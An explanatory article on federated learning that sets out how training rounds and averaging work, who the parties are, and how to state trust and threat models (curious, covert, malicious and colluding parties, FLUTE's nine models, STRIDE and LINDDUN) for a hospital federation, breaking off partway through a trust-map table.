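# Analysing trust between the parties in federated learning before choosing defences

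## What is federated learning, and who takes part in it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. The parties, called clients, can be phones or hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting update to a coordinating computer, called the server or aggregator. The server combines the updates into a new version of the shared model.

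McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term *federated learning* at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train models on phone data without moving it off the phones, because it could include everything a person types, including passwords. Google later used federated learning for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion, and Apple built a similar system for speech recognition in Siri (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, 2026). Other groups have trained models on medical records from several hospitals and payment data from several banks.

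The members of such a federation do not necessarily trust one another or the server. The protections they need depend on what each party can see and what it can alter, which follows from how training works.

### One training round

Training runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the available clients. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on wi-fi.
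2. The selected clients download the current model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data, adjusting the weights in small steps that reduce the model's error on that data.
4. The clients return their updates and the server combines them. It may drop the slowest clients once enough others have answered.
5. The server changes the shared model accordingly, and the next round begins.

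For step 4, McMahan and colleagues proposed a weighted average, which they called Federated Averaging or FedAvg. It is still the most common rule, according to Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ are the weights of client $k$ after local training in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total number held by the $K$ clients in the round.

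Suppose three hospitals train a model that consists of a single weight: a prediction, in days, of how long a patient will stay. The server sends out the value 6. Hospital A has one patient, who stayed 10 days. Hospital B has three, who stayed 4 days on average, and hospital C has six, who stayed 5 on average. Each hospital trains until the weight fits its own patients as well as it can, which under the usual squared-error measure means until the weight equals the local average. The hospitals return 10, 4 and 5, and the server computes

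$$\frac{1}{10}\cdot 10 + \frac{3}{10}\cdot 4 + \frac{6}{10}\cdot 5 = 5.2$$

This is the average stay of all ten patients, although no hospital handed over its records. An unweighted mean would give 6.33, because the one patient in A would count as much as the six in C. The hospitals could instead send the changes to the weight, which are +4, −2 and −1. Their weighted average is −0.8, and adding this to 6 again gives 5.2.

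Real models have millions or billions of weights, and clients stop after a few passes over their data, so the match with pooled training is only approximate and takes many rounds to reach. Averaging also works better when every client starts the round from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues tested this by averaging two digit-recognition networks. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either of them.

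The toy example has two problems. Hospital A's update is its only patient's length of stay. The server also has to trust the $n_k$ that each hospital reports. If A had claimed eleven patients, the new weight would have been 7.6.

### Phones, institutions and two ways of splitting data

Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device federations, made up of very many consumer devices, from cross-silo federations of a few organisations. Their typical characteristics differ in ways that matter for security:

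| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Phones and other consumer devices | Hospitals, banks, laboratories |
| Number | Up to $10^{10}$ | Usually 2 to 100 |
| Availability | A fraction at any one time; 5% or more of a round's clients drop out | Almost all clients, almost always |
| Identity | The server does not address clients individually; most take part at most once in a task | The server knows each client, which may join every round |
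| Split of the data | By person | By person or by attribute |

Cross-device federated learning can involve millions of phones. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes one run of Google's older system, which trained a Japanese keyboard model over 38 days in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, 8.5 million contributed and 20.5 million never received any work from the server. Phones also limit the size of the model, and the paper puts the practical limit at 10 to 20 million weights.

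Institutions can train much larger models. In *From Pilots to Production*, Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) describe a federation of three US nuclear-weapons laboratories that tested its system on language models of up to 70 billion weights, then used it to train on proprietary data spread across the three sites. Another federation used four supercomputers to adapt a model of 7 billion weights to chemistry in eight rounds.

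Banks that train a model together can identify one another, sign contracts and sue each other. This is impossible with ten million phones, some of which may run altered software. But institutions may be business rivals, and a bank that contributes good data may improve a competitor's fraud detection. Members of a cross-silo federation often keep the finished model to themselves, while a keyboard model can end up on hundreds of millions of devices.

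The hospital example is a horizontal federation, in which every client holds the same kind of record about different people. In a vertical federation, the clients hold different facts about the same people. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, give the example of a bank and a telecoms operator in one city that share some customers but hold different records about them.

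FedAvg does not fit the vertical case, because neither company has all the inputs the model needs. The clients have to match their records, then pass intermediate results to each other during training so that each can do its part of the calculation. There may be no central server. A designer therefore has to reassess what each message reveals and to whom.

### The parties and what each can do

Avent and colleagues classify potential adversaries by what they can access: the client device, the server, the models produced by training, or the deployed model. The table below lists the server and its administrator separately, and adds outsiders on the network and the people the data describes. It applies to a basic horizontal system whose only protection is keeping raw data local.

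| Party | Holds | Sees | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People described by the data | Their own device, or nothing in the system if an institution has their records | Privacy notices and settings | Whether they take part, where they have the choice |
| Clients | Raw data and a local copy of the model | Every model version in the rounds they join | Their data, their update, the example count they report |
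| Server | The shared model and, briefly, the updates | Every update in every round, and who sent it | The choice of clients, the training program, the average, the model it sends out |
| Server administrator | Full control of the server machine | Whatever passes through that machine | The server's software |
| Analysts and engineers | The model design and training settings | Performance figures and released models, often from several runs | What the model learns to predict, how training proceeds, when it stops |
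| Users of the finished model | Access to the model, or a copy of it | Its answers, or all its weights if they can open the copy | Only the inputs they give it |
| Outsiders on the network | Nothing | Messages in transit, if these lack encryption | Messages in transit, if the receiver cannot detect tampering |

The people the data describes usually have the least power. Owners of Android phones could opt out of Google's older system and, with substantial effort, inspect the software on their phones, but they could not check what ran on the server. Patients are even further removed from the system, since the hospital is the client and they may never deal with the federation.

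Some misconduct happens before or after the training rounds. In Li and colleagues' account, a federation begins when a service provider advertises a task and clients bid to join it, and ends after the provider has paid rewards and published the model. A client can exaggerate its data or computing power to win a place, and overstate its costs at the end to collect a larger reward.

One organisation, or even one person, can hold several roles. In the older system for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, Google operated the server, employed the administrators and engineers, and wrote the client software. A hospital in a cross-silo federation is both a client and a user of the finished model, and if it also hosts the server, it sees every other client's updates. A rule that administrators must not show updates to analysts gives no protection when one person does both jobs.

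Google's newer Gboard system divides the server's work among several parties. A workload author writes the program that will process the data, a pipeline operator starts it and receives the results, and someone else may own and run the machines. A separate key service controls which programs can decrypt data, and outside verifiers can read the approved programs in a public log. Daly and colleagues note that the author and the operator are often the same entity, so there can be fewer independent parties than roles.

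### Why local data is not a guarantee of privacy

Keeping raw data with the clients reduces what others can learn. A client computes its update from its data, so the update can't contain more information about that data than the data itself, and it generally contains much less. McMahan and colleagues made this argument in 2016, but they also warned that clients must still place some trust in the server, and that with certain simple text models an update reveals exactly which words a person has typed.

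The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) sorted the known attacks into two classes in *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024). Some recover training data from the updates. Others need only the finished model, because large neural networks memorise some of their training examples. Protection against the first class is called input privacy, and protection against the second is called output privacy. NIST, the US standards institute and CDEI's partner in this work, has stressed that a complete system needs both. Even if every update is hidden, someone may still be able to extract a person's record from the finished model.

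The size of the danger is a matter of judgement. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write in their introduction to the method that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users", but the attacks they survey contradict this. Kotevska and colleagues hold that federation reduces the movement of data but not the risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, takes a more convincing middle position in *TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025). It rates sharing weights as less risky than sharing whole datasets, and expects reconstruction to be difficult and to succeed for only a fraction of the data. But it warns against assuming that updates or models are anonymous, and wants each case assessed separately.

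Local data can also make cheating easier, since neither the server nor the other clients can inspect what a client trained on.

Google no longer defines federated learning by where the data is kept. The definition in Avent and colleagues' survey required raw data to stay with the client. In 2024 Daly and colleagues instead required that the client control which programs may use its data and how far they must anonymise the results. Google's newer Gboard system accordingly uploads encrypted training examples to protected hardware on its servers. Avent and colleagues had argued strongly against that design in 2019 because a hardware failure would expose raw examples, not just updates. Several researchers co-wrote both the survey and the 2024 paper.

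### The tools in brief

Three cryptographic tools mainly hide the clients' contributions. Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single update. In the hospital example, the server would learn that the ten patients stayed 52 days in total, but not that hospital A's patient stayed 10 days.

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A server can use it to add up updates it cannot read, and whoever holds the key can then decrypt the total. Secure multi-party computation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Each party learns only the result meant for it and whatever can be inferred from that result.

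Differential privacy mathematically limits what a result reveals about any one person or client by adding some noise. A parameter called epsilon sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon means stronger protection but usually a less accurate model.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. It lets people use a program on someone else's computer without relying on that computer's administrator not to interfere with it. Through a process called attestation, the hardware provides signed proof of which program the TEE is running. Someone still has to read the program's code to find out whether it protects anyone.

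Robust aggregation combines the updates so that a few bad ones have limited effect. It defends against poisoning, in which a client sends false updates or trains on falsified data to damage or steer the shared model.

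## How can the trust placed in each party be stated precisely?

Anyone who calls a server "trusted" should also say what it is trusted to do. The three hospitals in the earlier example may rely on their server to keep updates secret, to calculate the average correctly, or to be running when a round is due. A server can be trustworthy in one of these ways but not the others. If one hospital hosts it, the staff there may calculate the average correctly while reading their rivals' updates. If the hospitals encrypt their updates so that the server can't read them, the server could still send out a false average or shut down halfway through a round.

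eCampusOntario's textbook *Winning the Battle for Secure ML* (2025) defines a trust model as one that classes each actor as trusted, untrusted, or partially trusted. A partially trusted actor is trusted to do or not do certain things. Most parties in a federation are partially trusted, so the designer has to write out what each one is trusted to do or not do. *FuSeFL* (2025), a design in which servers hold the model only in secret fragments, does this for the model's owner, who may coordinate training but must not see the clients' data or the unfinished model.

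Trust can also run in one direction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models that estimate biological age from molecular measurements held at several medical centres, as described in *A Trust-Network-Based Federated Learning Framework for Multi-Center Aging Clock Prediction*. In their scheme, centre A may be willing to send its model to centre B while B refuses to send anything to A. The model travels along the permitted links without a server, and each centre trains it further. The resulting model made smaller errors than models centres trained alone, and did about as well as FedAvg. For that comparison, however, the researchers put the centres in random order and assumed that each trusted the next, so the links did not come from agreements between real institutions.

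### Curious, covert and malicious parties

A threat model states which parties may misbehave, how, with whom, and within what limits. An *honest-but-curious* (or semi-honest) party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it sees. A *malicious* party may depart from the protocol in any way.

A party can be malicious in this technical sense without having bad intentions. *PoCoFL* (2026), a framework that accepts only updates that comply with an agreed policy, treats any participant that deviates from the policy as an adversary, whether the cause is an attack, a fault or negligence. This is sensible because a hospital with a broken data export can also damage the model.

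The assumption that parties are merely curious needs justification. *FuSeFL* argues that formal agreements and laws such as HIPAA, the US health-privacy act, and the EU's GDPR limit the risk that clients will deviate from the protocol. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, but less so for the mobile devices that the paper also lists as possible clients.

Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed a category between honest-but-curious and malicious parties. They considered the honest-but-curious assumption suitable only for parties that essentially trust each other, and found protection against malicious parties too inefficient for most uses. A *covert* party is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Their definition guarantees that the honest parties will detect any cheating with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor.

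In one example, two parties perform a calculation together. The first party prepares a scrambled version of the calculation, which the second can run without learning the first party's input. To discourage the first party from scrambling a different calculation, the protocol requires two copies. The second party picks one at random for the first party to unscramble for inspection, then runs the other. If one copy is false, the second party has a one-in-two chance of detecting it. With ten copies, this chance, called the deterrence factor, rises to nine in ten. The two-copy version, in its weakest variant, requires only about twice the resources of a protocol for honest-but-curious parties.

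This model suits many cross-silo federations, because a participant such as a bank would rarely risk its reputation by cheating when it has an even chance of being caught. It suits federations of phones less well, because a user who loses one account for cheating can often open another.

### Comparing a protocol with an ideal helper

It is hard to list everything that a secure protocol must prevent, and a designer may forget something. Cryptographers avoid the list by comparing the protocol with an imaginary one that is secure by definition:

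1. Imagine a helper that nobody can corrupt. Each hospital privately tells the helper its number of patients and their average stay. The helper calculates the overall average, 5.2 days, and tells the hospitals only that.
2. Now take the real protocol, which has no such helper, and let an attacker control some of the hospitals.
3. The protocol is secure if the attacker can do no more harm in it than an attacker could do in the imaginary version.

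Aumann and Lindell state the standard definition as follows. For every efficient attacker $A$ on the real protocol $\pi$, there must be an efficient attacker $S$ on the ideal version such that, for all inputs $x$ and every set $I$ of parties under the attacker's control,

$$\{\mathrm{IDEAL}_{f,S(z),I}(x,n)\} \stackrel{c}{\equiv} \{\mathrm{REAL}_{\pi,A(z),I}(x,n)\}$$

Here $f$ is the function to compute, $z$ is whatever the attacker knows beforehand, and $n$ sets the strength of the cryptography. Each side describes the honest parties' results and everything the attacker can work out. The sign in the middle means no efficient program can distinguish the two sides.

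A protocol that passes this test can still allow harms that the ideal helper allows. The helper does not check its inputs, so hospital A could still distort the average by exaggerating its patient count. Even the correct average can reveal private data. If hospitals B and C know that there are ten patients in all, they can multiply the average of 5.2 by 10 to get 52 days, subtract their own totals of 12 and 30, and learn that A's only patient stayed 10 days.

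The standard definition does not guarantee availability either, because it lets the attacker receive its result first and then tell the helper not to answer the honest parties.

Aumann and Lindell give the helper an extra rule for covert parties, which lets an attacker ask to cheat. The helper announces the attempt to everyone with a probability equal to the deterrence factor. Otherwise, the attacker sees all the inputs and chooses the results the others receive. In the strictest version of the rule, an attacker who is caught learns nothing, and a deterrence factor of 1 then gives the same security as the standard definition for malicious parties.

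### Collusion and limits on corruption

Hospitals B and C could work out A's data because they colluded by pooling what they knew. Colluding parties can also coordinate what they do, for example by sending false updates that reinforce one another. Avent and colleagues distinguish collusion among clients in a single round from collusion across rounds, in which earlier participants help later ones.

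TU Berlin's online course text *The Threat Model for Federated Aggregation* states that "a privacy claim without a threat model is meaningless". According to the text, secure aggregation usually assumes that the server is honest-but-curious and may collude with a limited number of clients.

Allowing for collusion need not make the model less accurate. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) describes a training method tested with 100 clients, 5 or 10 of them malicious. With five malicious clients, the method performed about as well when they all colluded with the server as when nobody colluded. But the privacy guarantees in these tests were very weak. On a digit-recognition task, epsilon exceeded 26, which allows an outcome to be hundreds of billions of times as likely with a client's data as without it.

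The number of bad parties a protocol can withstand depends on how they behave. Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer (1999), in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, summarise the classic limits for protocols that stay secure however much computing power the attacker has. If every pair of parties has a private channel, these protocols can withstand fewer than half of the parties being curious, or fewer than a third being malicious. Among ten hospitals, the limits are four curious or three malicious. A broadcast channel, which ensures that everyone receives the same message, raises the limit for malicious parties to four.

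*On Achieving the "Best of Both Worlds" in Secure Multiparty Computation* (Ishai, Katz and colleagues, 2010) compares two kinds of protocol. Protocols that assume an honest majority can guarantee that everyone gets the result, but they become completely insecure if the majority is dishonest. Protocols without that assumption withstand any number of dishonest parties, but they cannot guarantee a result if even one party is dishonest. A designer who cares more about secrecy than availability may prefer the second kind.

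The threat model must also state when the attacker chooses its victims. Under fixed (or static) corruption, it chooses them before the protocol starts. Under adaptive corruption, it can take over more parties during the protocol, using what it has learned so far. In a further variant, owners can regain control of their machines by cleaning them. This matters in federated learning because training can take weeks. Google's Japanese keyboard model, for example, took 38 days to train. Over that time, an attacker limited to 10% of the clients at any one moment might control far more than 10% in total.

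Avent and colleagues use "static" and "dynamic" differently, to describe whether the attacker can change its method during training. A hospital that joins every round can adjust its false updates as the model changes, but a phone that takes part only once cannot.

Simple limits on the number of bad parties also do not account for honest parties with bad connections. Brazitikos and Zikas argue that these parties need a separate category, since they follow the protocol but some of their messages get lost. In a cross-device federation, counting every phone that drops out as malicious would use up much of the limit.

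### One system, several privacy levels

Avent and colleagues' table of threat models adds levels of misbehaviour to each party's access. For clients and servers, the adversary is anyone with root access (full control of the machine), whether a legitimate administrator or an intruder. An honest-but-curious adversary can only read the messages that reach the machine, while a malicious one can also tamper with training. Secure hardware may weaken the threat model by limiting what either adversary can see or change.

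The other two entries concern people who receive models. Exactly what to release to engineers and analysts is an important design question. The rest of the world's access depends on how far someone has compromised a device that holds the deployed model, and only a full compromise exposes the weights.

A system may protect strongly against one of these people and not against another. Avent and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has one differential-privacy limit for the analyst, another for the server administrator, and a third for an adversary stronger than the designers planned for. The table uses their symbols with invented values. The last column gives $e^{\varepsilon}$, the largest factor by which one person's data can change the probability of any outcome.

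| Adversary | Limit | Invented value | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who sees only the results | $\varepsilon'$ | 1 | 2.7 |
| Someone who can read everything on the server but not alter it, controls up to a share $\gamma$ of the clients, and cannot break cryptography of strength $\sigma$ | $\varepsilon$ | 2 | 7.4 |
| Someone who exceeds those limits | $\varepsilon_0$ | 8 | 2,981 |

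Advertising this system as having "an epsilon of 1" would be accurate only for the analyst. Avent and colleagues want protection to weaken gradually when an assumption fails, a principle they call privacy in depth.

*Efficient Full-Stack Private Federated Deep Learning with Post-Quantum Security* (2025) divides the threats by stage instead: attacks on the updates, on the intermediate models, and on the deployed model. A protocol has "full-stack privacy" only if it protects clients' data at all three stages. This division helps to find gaps, but it does not replace a list of the parties, because a hospital that hosts the server can attack at every stage, while an outside customer may see only the deployed model.

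### The nine threat models of FLUTE

FLUTE is an EU-funded project on federated learning for prostate cancer. It builds on TRUMPET, an earlier European platform for hospitals. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the threats that motivated TRUMPET included a curious aggregator, insiders who disrupt training, and attackers who intercept messages.

HL7 Europe's *Threat model and attacks*, part of FLUTE's draft requirements, describes two of TRUMPET's threat models. In one, all parties are honest-but-curious. In the other, at least 80% of the parties are honest, counting both the data owners and the aggregator. FLUTE replaces the fixed 80% with an adjustable fraction $t$, adds a version that counts data, and makes separate assumptions about TEEs, the protected areas of a processor:

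| Participants | Secure hardware |
|---|---|
| All follow the protocol and do not collude | No TEE is trustworthy |
| At least a fraction $t$ of the parties is honest; the rest may collude | At least $t$ TEEs are honest |
| Honest data owners hold at least a fraction $t$ of the data | All TEEs are honest |

Any assumption on the left can go with any on the right, which gives nine threat models.

The hardware column is there because a TEE adds another party, the chip's manufacturer. HL7 Europe notes that most chip makers are based outside Europe and that trusting them is not always justified. It suggests combining TEEs from several manufacturers so that the protection fails only if all of them are malicious. FLUTE also allows for data hubs, which collect records from several institutions. A hub may be honest while a hospital that supplies its records colludes with outsiders.

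The honest share of a federation can be very different when measured by data rather than by party. Suppose eight honest hospitals hold 500 records each and two dishonest ones hold 3,000 each. The federation is 80% honest by party but only 40% honest by data. Under FedAvg, which weights updates by the number of examples, the two dishonest hospitals would have 60% of the weight in each new average.

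The server also changes the count. If a separate, honest organisation runs it, nine of the eleven parties (82%) are honest and the federation meets TRUMPET's condition. If that organisation is dishonest, only eight (73%) are honest and the federation does not meet the condition.

Whether to count the hospitals or measure their share of the data depends on the protection. The share of the data matters for a weighted average. If a protocol splits a decryption key equally among the hospitals, the number of hospitals matters, because a small clinic's piece counts as much as a large hospital's.

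Labels such as "honest-but-curious" can mislead because they can cover different assumptions about collusion. FLUTE's honest-but-curious parties do not collude, whereas the honest-but-curious server in the usual model of secure aggregation may collude with some clients. Two systems could therefore both be described as secure against "honest-but-curious" parties but protect against different threats.

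### When one threat model is stronger than another

Fitzi and colleagues provide a precise way to compare threat models. They describe each possible attack by a pair $(D, E)$, where $D$ is the set of parties the attacker controls and $E$ is the set of further parties whose information it can only read. One pair contains another under this rule:

$$(D', E') \subseteq (D, E) \iff D' \subseteq D \ \text{ and } \ D' \cup E' \subseteq D \cup E$$

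The stronger attacker controls every party that the weaker one controls, and can at least read every party that the weaker one can read.

Suppose there is a server $S$ and a hospital $A$. If the only threat is a curious server, the pair is $(\varnothing, \{S\})$, and if the only threat is a malicious hospital, it is $(\{A\}, \varnothing)$. Neither pair contains the other, so neither threat model is stronger. They also call for different defences, because secure aggregation hides A's update from the server but does not stop A from sending a false one. An attacker who controls the hospital and reads the server has the pair $(\{A\}, \{S\})$, which contains both of the others and is therefore strictly stronger than either.

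A complete threat model is a list of such pairs, any one of which may occur. One model is at least as strong as another if every pair in the second fits inside some pair in the first, and strictly stronger if the reverse is not true. A model that allows for a curious server or a malicious hospital, but not both at once, is therefore weaker than one that allows for both at once. *PoCoFL*, for instance, considers malicious clients and a malicious server as separate adversaries, so its guarantees should not be read as covering collusion between them.

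The rule also applies to limits on how many parties are malicious or curious. "Up to three malicious hospitals" is strictly stronger than "up to two". But "up to three malicious hospitals" and "up to four curious hospitals" cannot be ranked, because the first allows tampering and the second lets the attacker read data from more hospitals.

FLUTE's hardware assumptions can be ranked by strength, because a system that is safe when no TEE is trustworthy is also safe when some or all of them are. Its two ways of counting honest participants, by party and by share of the data, cannot be ranked. The ten hospitals above pass an 80% test by party but fail it by data. If two honest hospitals instead held 85% of the records and the other eight participants were small, dishonest clinics, the federation would pass by data but fail by party.

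Listing exactly which sets of parties might be corrupt can reveal options that are missed by only limiting how many might be. For three parties, the earlier protocols that Fitzi and colleagues cite withstood any one curious party. Their own protocols withstand an attacker who either reads the first party's data or takes full control of the second or third party. Three hospitals could use these protocols if they trust a particular one of the three not to tamper.

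Hirt and Tschudi (2013), in *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation*, argue that such lists fit reality better than simple limits, particularly for small groups. However, the lists can grow exponentially with the number of parties. Ten hospitals form 1,024 possible sets, which a computer can handle easily. For millions of phones, a limit on the share of bad clients is the only practical choice.

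Under the standard definitions, a protocol that is secure against malicious parties is not always secure against curious ones, even though malicious parties are the stronger threat. Hazay and Lindell (2010) show this in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*. In the ideal version, only a malicious party may replace its input before sending it to the helper. If curious parties may do the same, any protocol that is secure against malicious parties is also secure against curious ones.

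### Towards a common model

Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool, winners in a UK–US prize challenge on privacy technology, complained in a 2024 interview that there was still no formal model able to describe the different assumptions. They said that researchers use different threat models even for an attack as well studied as poisoning, which makes methods hard to compare. The interview, RTAU's *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, appeared on a UK government blog.

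The complaint is only partly fair, because Fitzi and colleagues' pairs had been available for 25 years and can describe who is curious, who is malicious and who may act together. However, the pairs don't cover how much data a party holds, how often it takes part, or whether it trains on false records, all of which matter in federated learning.

*Differential Privacy on Trust Graphs* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of who trusts whom with their data. Each party is a point, and a line connects two parties if they trust each other. The privacy condition applies to everyone a party is not connected to. Even if all these outsiders pool every message they see, those messages must be almost equally likely whatever that party's data is.

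Two familiar arrangements are special cases of the graph. It is a star if everyone trusts one central analyst. If nobody trusts anyone, it has no connections, and each party must add noise to its own data before sending it. Most real federations fall between these two cases.

The model shows how much accuracy trust can buy. Suppose the parties want to add up numbers between 0 and $\Delta$. They choose a group of collectors such that every other party trusts at least one of them. Each party sends its number to a collector it trusts, and each collector adds noise to its subtotal and publishes it. The expected squared error of the total is at most

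$$\frac{2\Delta^2 |T|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|T|$ is the number of collectors. Ten hospitals that all trust one analyst need a single dose of noise. If they trust nobody, they need ten doses, and the squared error is ten times as large. If two of the ten can act as collectors for the rest, it is only twice as large. Ghazi and colleagues also tested their methods on nine real networks, including email and social networks, and found that the loss of accuracy could be much smaller than when nobody trusts anyone.

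This privacy guarantee can fail if a single trusted neighbour is untrustworthy. A second version of the model therefore protects each party even if up to $t$ of its neighbours are compromised and it does not know which. Both versions cover only secrecy, so they cannot express that one hospital trusts another to keep its data private but doubts the numbers it sends, or that it expects the other to drop out. FLUTE's scheme can count honest data and treat the hardware as untrusted, but it does not record which hospital trusts which.

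## How does a designer get from trust assumptions to threats and required tools?

Once designers have a threat model, they need to work out how the parties in it could harm a particular system and which of those harms to prevent. According to *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), the central security issue is where trust boundaries arise and what information crosses them.

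NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) reported that many organisations struggle with every step of deploying privacy tools, that most define their goals poorly, and that very few case studies exist. RTAU advises designers to start by stating the most important risks of their own deployment.

### The procedure

Suppose twelve hospitals want to train a model that predicts which patients will react badly to a certain drug. They hire a cloud company to run the server, and the drug company that makes the drug will receive the finished model. Their designer could proceed as follows:

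1. List the parties and the assets. The assets include the patients' records, the updates, the accuracy of the model and the ability to finish training. They also include facts about the hospitals, such as whether one of them took part in a given round.
2. Draw how data moves between the parties.
3. Mark each boundary where trust changes, for example where an update leaves a hospital and reaches the cloud company's machines.
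4. Write the trust map: a table of what each party can see or change, and what the others trust it to do or not do.
5. At each boundary, ask what the party on the far side could learn, alter or block.
6. Turn each threat into a requirement that someone can check. "Keep the updates safe" is too vague. "The cloud company learns only totals over at least five hospitals" is specific enough.
7. Pick candidate tools that meet the requirement.
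8. Add any party that a tool brings in, such as the maker of a secure chip, and repeat the earlier steps for that party.
9. Record the risk that remains, and who accepts it.

The steps expand on four questions that NIST's *Appendix C* uses for genomic data: "What are we working on?", "What could go wrong?", "What are we going to do about it?" and "Did we do a good job?" Teams revisit the questions as the design changes.

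The drawing in step 2 is usually a data flow diagram. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) describes its four elements: processes (running code), data stores, data flows, and external entities (people or code outside the designer's control). Security analysts added a fifth, the trust boundary, to separate areas with different levels of trust. In the example, each hospital has a database and a training program, the cloud company has an averaging program and a store for the model, and the drug company is an external entity.

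A badly placed boundary can hide a threat. In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi analysed a healthcare system with a single owner. They assumed that elements inside the same boundary could trust each other, so they did not examine the transfer of a model from the training program to the tuning program. When they asked four experts to review the results, one said that rogue employees were missing and another said that insider threats were. If the hospitals' designer draws one boundary around each hospital, the analysis will also miss an employee who copies the model onto a memory stick.

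### STRIDE and LINDDUN

Two checklists help with step 5. Microsoft developed STRIDE for security, and LINDDUN later adapted the idea to privacy. Each name is an acronym of the threats on the list.

| Checklist | Threat | Example in the hospital federation |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Spoofing | An outsider poses as a hospital and joins the training |
| STRIDE | Tampering | The cloud company alters the average |
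| STRIDE | Repudiation | A hospital denies having sent the update that damaged the model |
| STRIDE | Information disclosure | The cloud company reads one hospital's update |
| STRIDE | Denial of service | An outsider floods the server with traffic, so that no round finishes |
| STRIDE | Elevation of privilege | Someone with a hospital's account gains an administrator's rights on the server |
| LINDDUN | Linking | The drug company combines a patient's details from several sources |
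| LINDDUN | Identifying | Someone works out which patient a reconstructed record describes |
| LINDDUN | Non-repudiation | A patient cannot credibly deny an illness, because a log shows their record in the training data |
| LINDDUN | Detecting | The drug company finds out that a certain person was in the training data |
| LINDDUN | Data disclosure | The hospitals train on details the model does not need, and these leak |
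| LINDDUN | Unawareness and unintervenability | Patients never hear about the drug company and cannot object |
| LINDDUN | Non-compliance | The hospitals have no legal basis for using the records this way |

The security list includes the threat that a hospital can deny what it did, while the privacy list includes the threat that a patient cannot deny what they did. A detailed log helps prevent the first but may cause the second, so the hospitals should log their own actions but not which patients' records they used.

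A designer who looks only for attackers will miss some privacy threats. NIST notes that these threats can arise from inaction, such as failing to ask for consent, or from a system that works exactly as its designers intended.

The number of threats grows quickly. Jaal and Bahsi's version of STRIDE assigns all six threats to a process, four to a data store, three to a data flow and two to an external entity. The hospital federation has 13 processes, 13 data stores, 39 data flows and one external entity, so the designer would have to consider

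$$13 \cdot 6 + 13 \cdot 4 + 39 \cdot 3 + 1 \cdot 2 = 249$$

combinations. Drawing a single hospital to represent all twelve reduces this to 40, but leaves no place for a hospital that attacks another one. The diagram needs at least two hospitals. Another variant, STRIDE-per-Interaction, examines only flows that cross a boundary, of which there are 25 here.

STRIDE also doesn't show which threats matter most. Pulivarti, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Threat Modeling the Genomic Data Sequencing Workflow*, used it on a DNA-sequencing laboratory and its research partner. They found it well structured and suitable for beginners, but wrote that it "fails to tell a story" of how a threat becomes a real risk. To set priorities, they used data on real attacks to select ten key threats, and drew attack trees for some of them. An attack tree shows the steps an attacker must complete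 to reach a goal, so a defender can see where to block every route at once.

An analyst can fill in all six STRIDE categories without naming an attacker. "Information disclosure at the server" could involve an authorised cloud administrator acting alone, an administrator colluding with one of the hospitals, or an intruder, and these cases need different defences. *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026) makes this criticism and adds that no mainstream method models combinations of actors. The paper proposes its own method as the remedy, and Beyer works for a security firm, Oak Security. In the paper's comparison, that method gets full marks in every rated category, while two older methods, including attack trees, get partial credit for collusion. The claim that no other method considers collusion is therefore too strong, but designers who use STRIDE alone have to add it themselves.

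The LINDDUN and STRIDE checklists can also miss harms to institutions. In *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied both to an invented consortium of a national laboratory, a university, a hospital and an industrial partner. They argue that LINDDUN has no category for revealing whether an institution took part in training, and that STRIDE misses what the timing of an instrument's jobs reveals about research plans.

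The first criticism is only partly right. LINDDUN's "detecting" category covers participation, and though NIST defines it for individuals, a designer could easily extend it to hospitals. But the designer must first think of participation as an asset, which is why step 1 includes facts about the hospitals.

Communication times can leak information about who took part in training. Kotevska and colleagues cite a test on a very large supercomputer in which communication time per round rose from about 33 to 275 seconds as the number of clients grew to 96. Nobody has yet shown that an observer could use such timings to tell which institution took part, but the differences are large enough to notice.

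### Twelve hospitals, a cloud company and a drug company

The designer first assumes that the hospitals and the cloud company are honest-but-curious and that nobody colludes. This gives the following trust map:

| Party | Sees | Can change | Others trust it to | Others do not trust it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its own records and every version of the model | Its data, its update, its reported number of patients | Follow the protocol and share nothing with other parties | Resist studying the models, or have error-free data |
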